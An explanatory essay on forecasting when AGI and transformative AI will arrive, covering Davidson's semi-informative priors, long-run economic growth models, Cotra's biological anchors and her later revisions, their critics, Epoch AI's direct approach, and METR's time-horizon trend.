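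The starting date has a similarly small effect unless it is extreme. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, cuts it to 0.22%, but this counts a Bronze Age year the same as a modern one. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the estimate rose to about 3%.

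### Counting researchers and computation

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960 the same weight as 2020, when far more people worked on AI. Davidson's second version therefore counts a trial each time the total researcher-years spent on AI grows by 1%. It uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI will take. The total could be ten times what the field has spent so far or ten thousand times, and equal percentage steps spread the probability across that range.

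A field growing at a constant percentage rate gets a constant number of these trials each year, and more if it grows faster. Davidson chooses the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, gets the same forecast as it would with calendar years. AI has grown faster, at around 11% a year based on the number of published papers. A year of growth at 11% contains about two and a half times as many 1% steps as a year at 4.3%. By 2020 AI had therefore accumulated the equivalent of about 159 ordinary years of failed trials instead of 64, and the period to 2036 contains the equivalent of about 40 ordinary years of new trials instead of 16. Putting these into the earlier formula gives 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, which matches Davidson's result.

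Rapid growth therefore adds both failures and opportunities. The opportunities win because, with f at 1/300, even 159 failures are not very surprising.

In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run so far. To convert research into computation, Davidson uses an OpenAI study of ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while total research effort had roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. For 2036, Davidson assumes that computation will be 100 times cheaper than in 2020 and that the largest training run will cost either $100 million or $100 billion. The resulting probabilities are 7% and 13% respectively.

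Averaging these with three calculations that use biological anchors, which are estimates of the computation behind human intelligence, raises the central figure to 15%. Most of the increase comes from a later starting date. If AGI was out of reach until training runs became large enough, nearly all the failures since 1956 were inevitable and are not evidence about the chance of success now.

| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting from 2000 |
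|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

All the figures in the table are probabilities of AGI by 2036. The computation row depends on forecasts that can already be partly checked. Davidson's conservative scenario, which assumes lower spending, implies that the largest training run in 2036 will use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some eleven doublings above GPT-3. GPT-4, released in 2023, covered six of those doublings. When trials are defined by growth in computation, they were occurring much faster than this scenario assumed.

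### The combined estimate

Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report before publication, began *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about papers whose key assumptions are scattered throughout, though the assumptions that produce Davidson's final figures fit into one table.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
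| Weight on counting from 2000 instead of 1956 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

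Davidson adjusts these initial weights for the failures to develop AGI up to 2020. Suppose two versions start with equal weight, and one assigned a 50% chance to AGI not being developed by 2020 while the other assigned 25%. After the adjustment, the first has twice the weight of the second. Versions that assigned a very high probability to AGI by 2020 lose most of their weight.

With this adjustment, a forecaster who starts out more optimistic about AGI can end up giving it a lower chance. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on AGI being impossible and the rest on the calendar-year rule. With f = 1/50, the weight on impossibility grows to 37% by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.9%. With f = 1/10, the weight on impossibility grows to 67%, and the chance by 2036 is only 5.9%. A forecaster who expected AGI to be easy has to conclude, after 64 years without it, that it is probably impossible.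 Davidson takes this as a good reason to keep f below 1/20.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the central curve at about 6% by 2030, 10% by about 2044 and 11% by 2050. The curve flattens because Davidson assumes that growth in the number of AI researchers drops from 11% to 4% a year after 2036 and that spending on the largest training run levels off at $1 billion. Davidson acknowledges that these assumptions are crude, and the 20% for 2100 depends heavily on them.

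The low and high columns each combine several choices that all push the estimate in the same direction, and they are not the ends of a confidence interval. Davidson considers both quite extreme, but a critic who disputes the choice of reference classes could still reach an estimate outside that range.

### Whether a "first trial" means anything

The harshest criticism is that the model's trials do not have a constant chance of success. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the model useless for this reason. In the commenter's example, thousands of ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. The bulb became possible early in the nineteenth century, but the materials were poor and the theory was weak. By the time Thomas Edison started, there were dozens of working designs. The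 commenter argued that the chance per year is practically zero for a very long time and then rises steeply once the prerequisites are in place, so an estimate for the first year cannot be used to estimate the chance in later years.

Another commenter answered that Edison tested thousands of filament materials, each with about the same chance of working. The critic replied that these tests were only the last stretch of a much longer effort, which seems right.

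Davidson concedes that a constant yearly chance of AGI is unrealistic but argues that assuming one does little harm to the forecast. To test this, Davidson supposes that AGI requires several separate achievements, each of unknown difficulty, and keeps the chance of completing all of them within a century the same as before. The yearly chance now starts near zero, climbs, and overtakes the simple model's after 25 to 50 years. The probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred, because the new model shifts probability from the 1950s and 1960s to later years.

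This defence mostly justifies the size of the number, because the forecaster in the model does not know how many of the achievements are already complete, and only one may remain. Someone who believes that several large pieces are still missing should use a lower number, and someone who believes that the last piece is close should use a much higher one. The rule also cannot represent a forecast such as "probably between 2050 and 2070, but not before or after", because its probabilities always decline smoothly over successive trials. It is therefore much better suited to showing that AGI within a few decades is not absurd than to identifying a particular decade.

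The vagueness of the reference classes also makes it hard to produce different forecasts for similar milestones. AGI, an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher are all ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build, so a forecaster would probably choose about the same f for each, even though people expect them at different times, possibly years apart. Davidson acknowledges that the judgements behind f may not respond to small changes in the definition.

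Davidson may also have counted some evidence twice. He chose f in 2020, knowing that 64 years had passed without AGI. If that knowledge made 1/300 seem more natural than 1/50, the failures lowered the forecast twice.

### Evidence about how close AGI is

Davidson's report keeps strictly to the outside view. It excludes trends in AI systems' abilities, the opinions of the people who build them, and even the observation that current systems are still some way from AGI. Moving the calculation forward to the present shows the drawback of excluding this evidence.

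If no AGI exists by the end of 2026, the worked example will have 70 failures and ten years left until the end of 2036. The chance of AGI in those ten years is then 10 / (299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%, down from 4.2%. Nearly all of the fall comes from having fewer years left, since the chance for the next single year hardly changes, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. With f = 1/100 the ten-year chance is 5.6%, and with f = 1/1000 it is 0.9%.

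In those six years, AI went from GPT-3 to systems that write most of the code at Anthropic. The calendar-year rule counts each year as another failure, just as it would if the field had made no progress. The versions that count researchers and computation account for the growth in effort, but they also give no weight to progress short of AGI. Davidson did the equivalent calculation for the full weighted estimate and found that ruling out AGI up to 2025 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

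Davidson argues that a prior is only a starting point, which forecasters should then adjust using evidence about AI. Some forecasts don't need a prior. If Apple has announced the date of the next iPhone, for example, there is no reason to estimate it from the history of technology. A prior is also of little use when progress follows a steady, measurable path towards a known goal, as the number of transistors on a chip did for decades. Davidson wrote the report for cases where nobody can tell what fraction of the work is complete.

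A 4.6% chance of AGI by 2036 means odds of about 1 to 21, so raising it to an even chance takes evidence that is 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Suppose AI can do long programming tasks unaided by 2026 in 80% of the futures where AGI arrives by 2036, but in only 4% of those where it takes longer. Observing such AI by 2026 would then multiply the odds by 20. These percentages are invented, and 4% may well be too low, since AI could become excellent at programming and then stall in other areas. But a ratio of about 20 is plausible for the evidence from six eventful years, so a reader can accept Davidson's prior and still expect AGI soon.

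The reply therefore succeeds, but it makes the prior less important. People who forecast early dates should still be able to name evidence strong enough to overcome odds of 20 to 1 against. Sceptics shouldn't dismiss early dates either, because a chance of a few per cent in a single decade is significant for an event of this size.

Davidson's estimates rose sharply once the calculation included AI itself. A later takeoff model, which covers how AI could speed up its own development, gives an 89% chance of full economic automation before 2100 when run with Davidson's beliefs about the inputs, according to its *Monte Carlo analysis*. The prior gave a 20% chance of AGI, which is if anything an easier milestone. A participant in the discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that, across Open Philanthropy's work, the priors gave much later dates than Cotra's report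 and the takeoff model gave much earlier ones. The participant adds that these beliefs made little difference to the grants for technical research.

### Long-run economic growth

Economic history also offers an outside view of whether transformative AI is plausible, because Cotra defined it by its effect on economic growth. Her definition requires a tenfold speed-up, which Open Philanthropy explains as world output growing at 20% to 30% a year. Cotra gave such a speed-up about an 80% chance of happening by 2100. At 30% a year, the economy would double every two years and eight months, compared with more than twenty years at 3%.

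Over the long run, the growth rate of world output has risen as the world economy has become larger. Suppose an economy takes 100 years to double, then 50, then 25, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 years, so the curve reaches infinity 200 years after it starts.

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a model of this type to estimates of world output over many millennia. The model includes random shocks, so it produces a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* draws a more usable figure from the same model, a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

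Infinite output is impossible, so the model must fail before output reaches that point, and similar models have already failed. According to the essay that Open Philanthropy published, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures in 1960 and announced, evidently as a joke, that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

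*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits world output, G, from the year 1 to 1973 with the formula G = C / (t₀ − t)², where t is the year, C is a constant and t₀ is 2005.56. As t approaches t₀, the denominator shrinks to zero, so the formula predicts infinite output on 23 July 2005. The curve fits the historical data very well, but an extrapolation can match nearly two thousand years of history and still go wrong within a few decades because the process that generated the data has changed.

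Growth accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains both facts by a change that was probably in how people respond to wealth. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then richer societies began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. In the most plausible models, ideas become harder to find, so an economy needs ever more researchers just to keep growing at a constant rate. If the population no longer expands with output, growth is steady at best.

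If AI can do the work of people, including research, an economy can turn extra output directly into extra workers, which could restore the old feedback loop. The report defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year and assesses how likely it is by 2100.

None of this yields an independent date for AI. Roodman's 2043 comes from a curve that uses no data on computers, and it assumes that growth will start accelerating again, even though it has not sped up since about 1880. If AI causes that acceleration, the date depends on when such AI arrives, which is what the forecaster wanted to know. The growth literature is more useful for answering one objection to early dates, that a tenfold increase in the growth rate would be unprecedented and so must be very unlikely. Growth has sped up that much before, but the last 150 years of steady growth are evidence against the idea that acceleration happens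 by default.

### Jumps ahead of the trend

Both of these outside views assume that progress is fairly smooth. AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, searched the history of technology for exceptions. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten jumps of more than a century each on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The best-known of the ten is nuclear weapons, which suddenly multiplied the explosive power of a bomb of a given weight.

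A count of past jumps cannot supply a date either, but it affects how much to trust a date extrapolated from a trend. If a steady trend reaches some milestone in 2040, a jump equal to ten years of progress at the usual rate brings that forward to 2030, and a jump equal to a century makes the trend irrelevant. AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps, so its list does not show how likely any particular technology is to have one. The trend is still the better guess because jumps are uncommon, but they happen often enough that a forecaster who extrapolates should leave some probability on much earlier dates.

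## Forecasts from the computing power that human-level AI might need

Cotra's *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were running. Unlike Davidson's priors, Cotra's method requires a figure for the computation needed to train such a model, and nobody has ever trained one. Because the human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, Cotra used "biological anchors", which are estimates of the brain's computation and of the computation that produced the brain.

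The calculation has two halves. One is the number of FLOP that training would take with the algorithms of 2020. The other is the number of FLOP that a developer could buy in a later year, with an allowance for better algorithms. Training becomes affordable in the first year when

FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms ÷ gain from better algorithms ≤ FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the training run.

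Cotra used a wide probability distribution for the FLOP needed and single forecasts for the other three quantities. The probability for each year is the share of the distribution that lies within the amount of FLOP affordable by then.

### How much computation training might take

Three of the six anchors start from the brain's computing speed, which Cotra put at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, with a plausible range of several powers of ten. Machines are often less efficient than their natural counterparts, by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in the comparisons Cotra used, such as that between dialysis machines and kidneys. But DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar used about as much computation as a bee's brain and seemed about as sophisticated as a bee. A transformative model could also do without many skills that evolution gave people. Cotra settled on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for such a model,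 ten times the brain's figure.

At the ratios typical of neural networks, a model of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Larger models need more training data. Cotra estimated that the amount grows in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, which gives about 10¹³ data points for this model.

The last quantity is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but could be months or years for running a company. If each data point takes H seconds of experience, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × H, or H × 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra's full distributions centre on about ten times that. H could be anything from one second to 32 years, which changes the answer by a factor of a billion. Cotra considered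 it the largest source of uncertainty, so she split the range into three anchors.

The other three anchors take different routes:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸, partly because machines are less efficient and partly because AlphaStar, at 10²³, had not come close to transforming anything.
- **Evolution.** Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time since the first neurons, each with a brain like a nematode worm's, and added up all their computation.
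- **Genome.** The model is as fast as in the neural-network anchors but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and a horizon of years.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
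| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% because it implied a substantial chance that companies could already have trained a transformative model by 2020. The genome anchor is probably the hardest to defend, because a genome looks more like the design of a learning algorithm than like a trained network. Most of what an adult knows is not in the genome.

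### When a developer could afford it

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years, levelling off after about a millionfold improvement. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar quotes Cotra's warning that of all her estimates, the hardware forecasts were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken".

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040. She based the 2040 figure on what a large technology company could raise. Such companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and might borrow up to half of a market value near $1 trillion, but the final training run would be only part of a project's cost. In the long run, she capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's annual output. There is precedent for spending on that scale, since the Apollo programme's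 four peak years together cost 3.6% of one year's American output.

Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on the same ImageNet study that Davidson used, in which the computation needed for a given score halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, depending on the anchor, because researchers can tune an algorithm to an image test but not to a transformative model that does not exist yet. She also capped the total gain from algorithms at a factor of 100 for the anchors that need the least computation and 100,000 for the evolution anchor. She wrote that she had spent less time on the algorithmic trend than on any other main part of the model.

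The example below uses the medium-horizon anchor to show how these trends produce a date, assuming median values and simple exponential growth. As algorithms improve, the anchor's computing requirement halves every two years until it reaches a thousandth of its 2020 level.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Largest training run | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
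| 2030 | 9 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $4.6 billion | 7 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | 1.7 × 10³² | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $22 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $100 billion | 2.6 × 10³⁰ |
| 2045 | 3 × 10³¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10³¹ |

In 2025 the developer needs more than ten million times the computing power it has. The gap closes in 2044, a few years after algorithms reach their limit.

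In Cotra's full model, the trends level off gradually and 35% of the weight is on requirements larger than this one, so the median is later. According to Epoch AI, the model gives an 8% chance that training is affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Shortages of data or unforeseen technical problems could delay the AI beyond the date when training becomes affordable, and a cheaper route could bring it forward. Cotra guessed that these effects roughly cancel and rounded the median to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

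### Cotra's later forecasts

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that she no longer thought it required a model that could do nearly all remote work, especially science. She now thought that automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because the automated researchers would quickly develop the remaining capabilities. For example, if people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, automated researchers working ten times as fast would need one year.

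The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Programming offers plenty of training data and quick feedback, and an AI that programs well may not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. Cotra also gave some weight to the possibility that a language model of roughly brain size would be enough. She expected growing investment and automation to speed up research, and noted that AI had passed some benchmarks sooner than forecasters predicted.

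The simplest change was to her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low. Newer chips offered about 2.5 times as much computation for the money as the chip in her original estimate, large companies paid about 40% of the rental price she had assumed, and developers were using half of their chips' capacity instead of a third. In the other direction, she thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was less likely after technology shares fell.

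The ten-year shift therefore came partly from new evidence and partly from changing what had to happen for the forecast to come true. None of the changes directly corrected the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which later turned out to be the largest error.

In a later online discussion, Cotra gave a milestone considerably easier than transformative AI a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model's probabilities for transformative AI were about 5% by 2028 and about 10% by 2031 or 2032.

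### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that the amount of computation the brain uses depends on the algorithms it runs. An AI will run different algorithms, so the computation it needs will depend on which ones engineers find. A tiny fraction of evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP might be enough with a good algorithm, but even the full amount might not be enough with a poor one. Moravec's failed prediction of human-level AI by 2010 had also been based on counting the brain's operations.

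Yudkowsky also thought that progress comes from new paradigms, which a smooth curve of improving efficiency cannot represent. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, found these two arguments the most persuasive. On their own, they mostly make the date more uncertain, but Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's date was too late. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

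Karnofsky, then Cotra's colleague, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended her forecast as an upper bound on the date of transformative AI. He argued that training one enormous model is an unusually wasteful way to build such AI, so if even that will be affordable by some date, a better method should make the AI possible sooner. On this reading, Yudkowsky's new paradigms are a reason to expect AI before Cotra's date and don't undermine the bound.

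Treating the estimate of required computation as an upper bound answers the objection that brains and computers are too different to compare. It is a weaker defence of the median forecast, because Cotra treated 2050 as a central estimate, and an upper bound is a poor central estimate if methods that need less computation are likely. The bound also assumes that enough computation and data would eventually produce a transformative model. Someone who thinks that an essential idea is missing has no reason to accept it.

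David Schneider-Joseph found a more technical problem, in a comment that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Most of Cotra's comparisons between machines and nature had little to do with the AI of 2020, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000. Yet the model uses that answer as the computing requirement for 2020 and counts algorithmic progress only from then on. Had Cotra made the same estimate in 2000 and halved it every two years, the requirement for 2020 would have been about 1,000 times lower. She expected algorithmic progress to reduce the medium-horizon anchor's requirement by the same factor over the rest of the century.

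People with very different opinions can also use the method to get very different dates. Kokotajlo recalls adjusting the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet soon after its release and getting a median of about 2030. Hadshar kept Cotra's estimate of the FLOP needed, put in forecasts that superforecasters had made in a 2022 tournament, and got about 2090. Spending accounted for the largest part of that difference, because the superforecasters expected it to double every 8.4 years and Cotra every 2.5. A critic asked Kokotajlo why he did not admit that his intuition came first. He answered that working with the model had changed his intuition. That may well be true, but a reader cannot tell from the final date alone whether the intuition or the model came first.

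### Epoch AI's direct approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published an alternative, the direct approach, that does not rely on biology. It starts from scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's prediction error to its size and its training data. Some error is unavoidable because nobody can always guess the next word. The rest shrinks as the model and its training data grow, and it measures how far the model's text differs statistically from human text.

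Suppose a perfect judge reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and tries to tell whether a person or the model wrote it. If the remaining error is 0.01 in natural-logarithm units, each token shifts the logarithm of the judge's odds by about 0.01 on average. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the judge needs a total shift of ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 300 tokens. With an error of 0.001, the judge needs about 3,000 tokens.

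The argument is that a model whose writing is indistinguishable from a scientist's throughout a research paper could do the scientist's part in producing such papers. The forecaster chooses a length, works out how small the model's error must be, and uses the scaling law to convert that error into FLOP. Human readers are worse than a perfect judge, so the forecaster can relax the requirement somewhat. The forecaster then uses trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to convert the FLOP into a date, as in Cotra's model.

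The main weakness is using the ability to imitate text as a measure of the ability to do the work. An AI could be excellent at research and still write in a way that any careful reader would recognise, so the method can greatly overestimate the computation needed. It can also underestimate it, because a paper leaves out most of the failed experiments and practical work behind it. The estimate also depends heavily on the length of text chosen. With the exponents that DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022, making text indistinguishable over ten times the length takes roughly three million times the computation. The length plays much the same role as Cotra's effective horizon and is about as hard to determine. As *Timelines to Transformative AI* points out, both approaches also assume the scaling hypothesis, that larger training runs will keep producing more capable systems.

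### How the 2020 inputs compare with the record

Cotra's forecast of the largest training run in 2025 was close. She expected it to cost $1 billion, which would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at her original estimate of the price of computation. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Two errors partly cancelled, because a dollar bought far more computation than she had assumed but developers probably spent less than $1 billion on any single run. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost perhaps $400 million to train.

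Cotra's forecast for the years after 2025 looks much too slow. She expected spending to grow by 36% a year and hardware to improve by 32%, so the largest training run would grow about 1.8-fold each year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth of frontier training runs at fivefold a year. Companies' total spending on computation is also rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include serving customers and running experiments, so they are not directly comparable with Cotra's figure for one training run.

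Cotra's forecast was furthest off on algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander reviewed it in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), using John Crox's comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the gain was about 200%, which halves the computation needed every seven or eight months. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Spending and hardware prices were close to the forecasts. Cotra had also left out a smaller factor, longer training runs.

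Alexander traces the error to ImageNet. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on that task, while frontier language models still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra then assumed an even slower rate than the ImageNet one. The blogger Nostalgebraist had criticized this part of the model at the time because it rested on one paper about image classifiers. His main objection, which Alexander considers less important in hindsight, was that the whole model depended on Moore's law continuing.

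The threefold figure is uncertain. Researchers estimate it by comparing models of different dates and sizes. If the developers with the best algorithms also run the largest training runs, researchers will attribute to computation some gains that came from algorithms. If those developers run smaller ones, the error goes the other way. Prices provide a rough check. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen five- to tenfold a year. This is consistent with fast algorithmic progress, but these are prices for running models, not training them, and cheaper hardware and competition also lowered them.

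The worked example shows how much each error could matter. The table below repeats it with corrected inputs.

| Inputs for the medium-horizon anchor | Year training becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| Cotra's original inputs | 2044 |
| Ten times as many FLOP per dollar in 2020 | 2040 |
| The same, with training runs growing fivefold a year from Grok 4 until one costs 1% of American output | 2038 |
| Original hardware and spending, but algorithms three times better each year without limit | 2032 |
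| All the corrections together | 2030 |

Correcting Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and removing her limit on it moves the date by twelve years, three times as much as changing the starting price of computation. If algorithms improve threefold a year but still stop at a factor of 1,000, the forecast remains 2044, because algorithms already reached that limit by 2040 in the original forecast. At threefold a year, they would nearly reach it by the end of 2026. Alexander writes that correcting the single parameter of algorithmic progress would have brought the forecast very close to current ones, but in this example that is true only if the limit is also removed.

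Alexander also reports that Crox's corrected version of Davidson's takeoff model gives 2030. The new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034, and Crox's estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate moved it the rest of the way.

The anchors seem to have mattered less. Alexander argues that AI has already moved beyond tasks lasting seconds, that useful work rarely requires a horizon of years, and that the plausible middle is close to Cotra's average. METR's time horizons are only loosely comparable to Cotra's effective horizon, because METR's describe finished models, whereas Cotra's concerns how soon training provides useful feedback. A model can learn from quick feedback and still complete long tasks.

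Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, but that no new paradigm has arrived, because the move to models that reason at length before answering was too small to count. This seems slightly too kind to Cotra. Threefold progress a year multiplies efficiency by about 700 in six years. Whether or not that counts as a new paradigm, the model's largest error was about the algorithms engineers would find, and Yudkowsky had said that biology offers no help in predicting those.

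The error would have mattered less if the model's forecast had been more uncertain. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, criticised the model for using single values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices. Cotra's range for the FLOP needed spanned more than ten orders of magnitude, yet according to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance of human-level AI arriving by today's typical median date.

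It is also too early to say that 2050 was wrong. Transformative AI has not arrived, so Alexander can only compare Cotra's date with newer forecasts, including those of the AI Futures Project, with which he wrote *AI 2027*. The inputs to Cotra's forecast can be checked, however, because people have measured them.

With the corrected inputs, the anchors give predictions that people can check soon. Grok 4's training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After adjusting for five years of algorithms improving threefold a year, that is equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is already above the lifetime anchor's median. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the largest run will pass the short-horizon median of 10³¹ in about 2027 and the medium-horizon median in about 2030.

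The first of those trends cannot last indefinitely. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the largest training runs. Unless runs keep getting longer, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips must about double each year. A forecaster who extends the trend to 2030 therefore also needs to estimate how much of the world's supply a single developer could obtain.

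## Forecasts from measured trends in AI capability

Cotra had to guess how much computation human-level AI would need. Other forecasters measure what AI systems can already do, plot the results against time and extend the line. They avoid Cotra's guess but still have to guess how high the line must go before AI counts as an Automated Coder or as AGI. The measurement they use most is METR's time horizon.

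### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering and AI research. One example, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, is writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, without breaking any of the program's functions. This takes a human programmer about eight hours.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation, which has four steps:

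1. METR has skilled people attempt the tasks, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length.
2. An AI system attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the AI's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

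An AI's chance of completing a task that takes people time t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is its 50% horizon and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. If an AI has a 50% horizon of five hours and a β of 0.86, each fivefold increase in task length divides its odds of success by four. It would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of five-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be less than two minutes.

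A time horizon measures task length by how long the task takes a human. An AI with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in ten minutes, and it could not necessarily replace an employee for five hours of an ordinary day. METR does not report horizons at 99% reliability because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

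### The trend since 2019

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could do tasks that take a programmer about three hours, which is about 5,400 times as long as the two-second tasks GPT-2 could do in 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The overall trend stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper.

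| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two columns cover many of the same AI systems, so most of the difference between them comes from the tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty. Adding 73 tasks, revising 53 and removing 15 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, which is a reason not to give much weight to small changes in the slope.

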